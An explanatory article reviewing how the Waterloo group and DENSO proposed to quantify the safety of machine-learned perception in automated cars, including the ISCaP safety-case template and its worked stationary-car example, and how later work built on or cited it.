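Few companies seem to rely on a single opaque network. Ullrich and colleagues found in January 2026 that separate components still dominated in deployed vehicles, and they classed Tesla and Wayve as hybrids that keep some internal structure. Waymo said in Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) that it now uses end-to-end AI but still needs rules and maps for safety. NVIDIA uses a design close to the safety envelope of 2017. It runs a conventional system beside the learned one, and another layer chooses between their proposed paths, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit.

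The component-only rule therefore looks too strict to describe where the industry was going, but the difficulty that prompted it remains. In the Reuters story that Claims Journal republished, Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, said he would not call either approach safer. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into".

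## How did the Waterloo team propose to show that perception is safe enough?

Salay and Czarnecki wanted to quantify how often a perception component makes the kind of mistake that leads to a crash, so that a safety case could use the number. From 2018 to 2020 they worked on where perception errors come from and which are dangerous. In 2021 they and engineers from DENSO published ISCaP, a template for the part of the safety case that connects those errors to crashes.

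### Seven sources of uncertainty

The team had already argued that nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian is, so they needed another way to state what a perception component must achieve. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) treated perception as a kind of measurement. People who measure a length never learn its exact value, so under the international guide on measurement they estimate how far off the result might be and list everything that contributes to the error. Czarnecki and Salay wanted the same for perception, because a network's score on an unrepresentative test set is a poor predictor of how it will perform on the road. They listed seven contributing factors, which they had first presented at a workshop in 2018.

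| Factor | What can go wrong | How engineers might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Developers disagree about what counts as a pedestrian | Expert review, or counting how often labellers disagree |
| Coverage | The training and test data contain too few scenes of some kind | Labelling extra features, such as lighting, and counting them |
| Scene | Distance, clutter or a parked van hides part of the person | Comparing test results at different distances and levels of occlusion |
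| Sensor | Range, resolution or noise limits what the sensor picks up | Testing how sensitive the network is to sensor properties |
| Labelling | People label images wrongly | Established methods for comparing labellers |
| Model | Nobody knows exactly what the network has learned | Confidence measures that the network produces while driving |
| Operation | The road or the sensor's alignment differs from the training data | Detecting unfamiliar inputs |

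The factors also affect one another. If developers can't agree whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, they may collect the wrong scenes, and labellers will give the same image different labels.

This was a short position paper without experiments, and it gave no way to combine the seven factors into one figure. The group later studied some of the factors separately. They generated artificial road scenes in which they could vary the rain, cloud and puddles to see how each affected a network. They also put much of their effort in 2018 and 2019 into detecting unfamiliar inputs. The results were apparently disappointing, since Czarnecki called this kind of detection "still far from being useful in practice" in a 2019 talk, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*.

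### Which mistakes are dangerous

Many perception errors pose no risk. If a car mistakes a distant van for a lorry, the error probably won't change how it drives.

In 2019, Salay, Matt Angus and Czarnecki proposed a way to separate harmless errors from dangerous ones in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*. They adapted failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out the consequences of each. Their version, CFMEA, is for components that classify objects. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), it identifies the ways such a component can fail and the level of risk.

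The researchers called their risk measure "incurred severity". It is the worst harm that could follow from the car's action after a wrong classification, minus the worst harm that could follow after a correct one. To calculate it, an engineer has to know how the car chooses its actions. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that the method did not yet cover objects that the car misses or puts in the wrong place.

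The 2020 paper PURSS deals with what the car should do when its perception is uncertain. Salay and Czarnecki wrote it with their Waterloo colleague Sean Sedwards and with Ignacio Alvarez, Maria Soledad Elli and Jack Weast of Intel. It extends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. One rule sets a following distance that leaves enough room to stop if the car in front brakes. If everyone follows the rules, there are no collisions, but the rules assume that the car perceives everything correctly.

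With PURSS, the perception component can report a set of possibilities instead of a single answer, and the car may take only actions that are safe for all of them. Suppose the car detects something in its lane but can't tell whether it is a moving vehicle or a fixed obstacle. Following it would be unsafe if it were an obstacle, so the car stops.

This lets engineers set stricter requirements for some facts than for others. In his talk, Czarnecki allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of error in judging whether anything is blocking the lane, and a one-in-10,000 chance in judging whether the obstruction is a vehicle. He also concluded that nobody could yet show that machine learning was reliable enough for collision avoidance, and that cars following these rules would drive more cautiously than people do, for instance when merging.

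### From missed images to crashes

ISCaP, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, was the group's most complete proposal. Hiroshi Kuwajima, Hirotoshi Yasuoka and Toshihiro Nakae of DENSO co-wrote it, and the company paid for part of the Waterloo researchers' work. The published example uses a public detector and a public dataset, so it does not assess a DENSO product.

Salay and colleagues used two sample claims from an earlier safety case template by Robin Bloomfield and others to explain the problem. The first was that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second was that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. A safety case needs the first claim, and developers can test the second, but the template did not show how to link the two.

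The 87 per cent figure alone isn't enough to judge whether the detector is safe. Missing a light in one frame may do no harm if the detector finds it a tenth of a second later, but if it misses the same light in every frame, the car may drive through a red light. The risk also depends on how often the car meets a light and what else might prevent a crash.

ISCaP breaks the problem down by scenario, such as a stationary car ahead or a left turn across traffic. For each scenario, the crash risk is the product of three factors:

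crash risk = exposure × dangerous misperception rate × crash rate

- **Exposure** is how often the vehicle is in the scenario.
- **The dangerous misperception rate** is how often, in that scenario, the perception component produces a sequence of errors that could make the car do something dangerous.
- **The crash rate** is how often a crash follows when the vehicle is in the scenario and the sequence occurs.

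Engineers need an upper bound for each factor. They multiply the three bounds, add up the results for all scenarios, and add an allowance for scenarios that nobody thought of. They can also start with an acceptable total and divide it among the scenarios.

For the allowance, the researchers suggested using an American list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. They acknowledged that this assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. That is doubtful, because a network can fail to see something that no person would miss.

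The middle factor is hard to measure directly, since a good detector will rarely produce a dangerous sequence. ISCaP therefore divides each scenario by conditions that affect perception without affecting how the car drives, such as lighting or the colour of other cars. Engineers test the detector on single frames in each condition, and then use a formula to estimate how often the errors will add up to a dangerous sequence. The tests count only the errors that matter for the scenario. (In the paper's printed definition of this measure, a "not in" sign appears where "in" belongs. The text and the results count the dangerous frames.)

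Retraining the network changes only the single-frame results at the bottom of the argument, so engineers can repeat those tests and recalculate everything above them without rebuilding the safety case. Salay had worked on a similar problem in Toronto, where he and Kokaly looked for ways to reuse a safety case after a design change.

### A stationary car ahead

The researchers worked through one scenario in detail, in which an automated car is travelling at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. The automated car's detector, PointPillars, checks lidar data for objects ten times a second, and a tracker stores what the detector has found.

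Normally the car begins braking gently about 35 metres away and stops with four metres to spare. In the worst case the researchers found, it stops braking 19.65 metres away and accelerates for 0.48 seconds. It is then going at roughly 34 km/h with about 15.5 metres left, which is almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop, so it will crash if it accelerates any longer.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. But the tracker keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector has to miss the stationary car in at least 14 frames. The whole approach lasts up to 55 frames.

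The researchers took their test data from KITTI, a well-known collection of recordings from a small German city. They selected frames with a car ahead and divided them into ordinary and crowded scenes. Crowded scenes had more than ten objects within 40 metres, and the researchers expected more misses there.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
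| Upper bound on that rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes of this type | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. The researchers assumed that the car meets a stationary car every 500 metres. The moving car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the exposure is 0.0022. They also assumed that 14 misses always cause a crash, so multiplying 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ by 0.0022 gives the final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

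At 1.11 metres per frame, that is about one crash per 5,000 kilometres, or about 320 per million miles, though the paper does not make this conversion. The rate is more than three times the 89 per million miles in the sample claim, which covered crashes of every kind. But it is an upper bound for one scenario. The evidence can't rule out a crash rate that high, and the true rate could be far lower.

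Crowded scenes account for about 89 per cent of the bound, even though the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the researchers tested only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide margin for error, and the chance of 14 misses rises very steeply with the miss rate. If they had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same 4.5 per cent miss rate, the final bound would have been about nine times lower. A developer who looked only at the final figures might try to improve the detector in crowded scenes, but collecting more data would be a better first step.

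The margin may even be too narrow. The rate of 4.5 per cent comes from only three misses in 67 frames, and the paper uses an approximation that is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 15 per cent rather than 11 per cent, which would make the final bound about 16 times higher.

### Misses that come together

A more serious problem is the assumption that a miss in one frame is independent of misses in other frames. Salay and colleagues considered this reasonable for ordinary cars but acknowledged that it fails for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an oddly shaped vehicle once will probably keep missing it.

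Assuming that misses are independent makes long runs of them look very unlikely, so the bound can be far too low. At the opposite extreme, the detector would see a given car either in every frame or in none. A miss rate of 5 per cent would then mean that the automated car fails to brake on one approach in 20, compared with the one in 10,000 that the researchers calculated. Real detectors are somewhere between these extremes, and the single-frame tests can't show where.

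Other research suggests that the danger of perception errors depends on how long they last as well as how likely they are. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports this result from deliberately feeding such errors to an automated driving system.

Some of the other assumptions make the bound too high. For example, it counts any 14 misses in an approach, even though the tracker could handle two separate runs of nine. But this overestimate doesn't reliably offset the independence problem, and it would hardly help for an unusual vehicle.

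The researchers listed several more limits. They looked only at missed cars, and assumed that the detector gets the position and speed right whenever it finds a car and that every other part of the vehicle works as designed. The data came from clear summer days. They left the allowance for other scenarios blank, and they had no systematic way to carry the uncertainty in each figure through to the final result. They had not yet studied in detail whether the method is feasible in practice, but planned to.

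The example therefore shows that single-frame tests can be connected to a crash rate and which data would improve the estimate most, but it does not show that PointPillars is safe enough.

### Later use

Czarnecki continued this work with DENSO after Salay's publications stopped. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, also used the example of braking for a stationary vehicle. They focused more on how errors develop over time, for instance by specifying the total time a detector may miss an obstacle. Their method starts with dangerous behaviour by the vehicle, such as an interruption in braking, and works backwards to the sequences of errors that could cause it. The method is meant for use with ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that involve no malfunction. Engineers can use the method's results as evidence in a safety case.

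Aniket Salvi, Mario Trapp and Gereon Weiss made the most direct recent use of ISCaP in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They kept the scenario, the tracker and the exposure of 0.0022, but used a camera-based detector and a large set of images with varied weather and lighting. They also used a program to find the conditions that affect perception. It sorted the images into ten groups, and they excluded two in which the detector was unreliable.

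They put the misperception rate in the other eight groups at 23 per cent. Their final bound was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, over 2,000 times the original, or about one crash every two kilometres by the same conversion as before. They left a safety expert to decide whether that is acceptable, but it is hard to see how it could be.

Salvi and colleagues also simplified the method by counting every missed frame as dangerous, although they repeated the point that a crash requires 14 misses. The main cause of their poor result is the detector's high miss rate on more difficult images, and probably not this simplification. A detector that misses 23 per cent of the time will often reach 14 misses over 55 frames, and the original formula would give a rate of roughly 40 per cent. The clear summer weather in the KITTI recordings may have made the original result look better than it would in everyday driving.

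Other recent work cites the Waterloo methods without testing them. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving lorry developer Torc, cites the 2019 method as an earlier application of failure analysis to a classifier. Torc's own method is to look for failures in each step of developing a network, starting with requesting and collecting the data.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite ISCaP in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They argue that safety cases for general-purpose AI often have to be made without a reliable record of the right answers, and that the supplier may change the model without notice. ISCaP would be difficult to use under these conditions because its tests need labelled data. It works well when a network is retrained, but engineers have to know about the change before they can test the network again.

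ISCaP counts the errors of a separate perception component, which an end-to-end driving network may not have. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a Waterloo thesis supervised by Czarnecki, argues that existing methods fail to capture how bad weather or a faulty sensor affects the decisions of such a network, and proposes a way to measure and predict the resulting risk.
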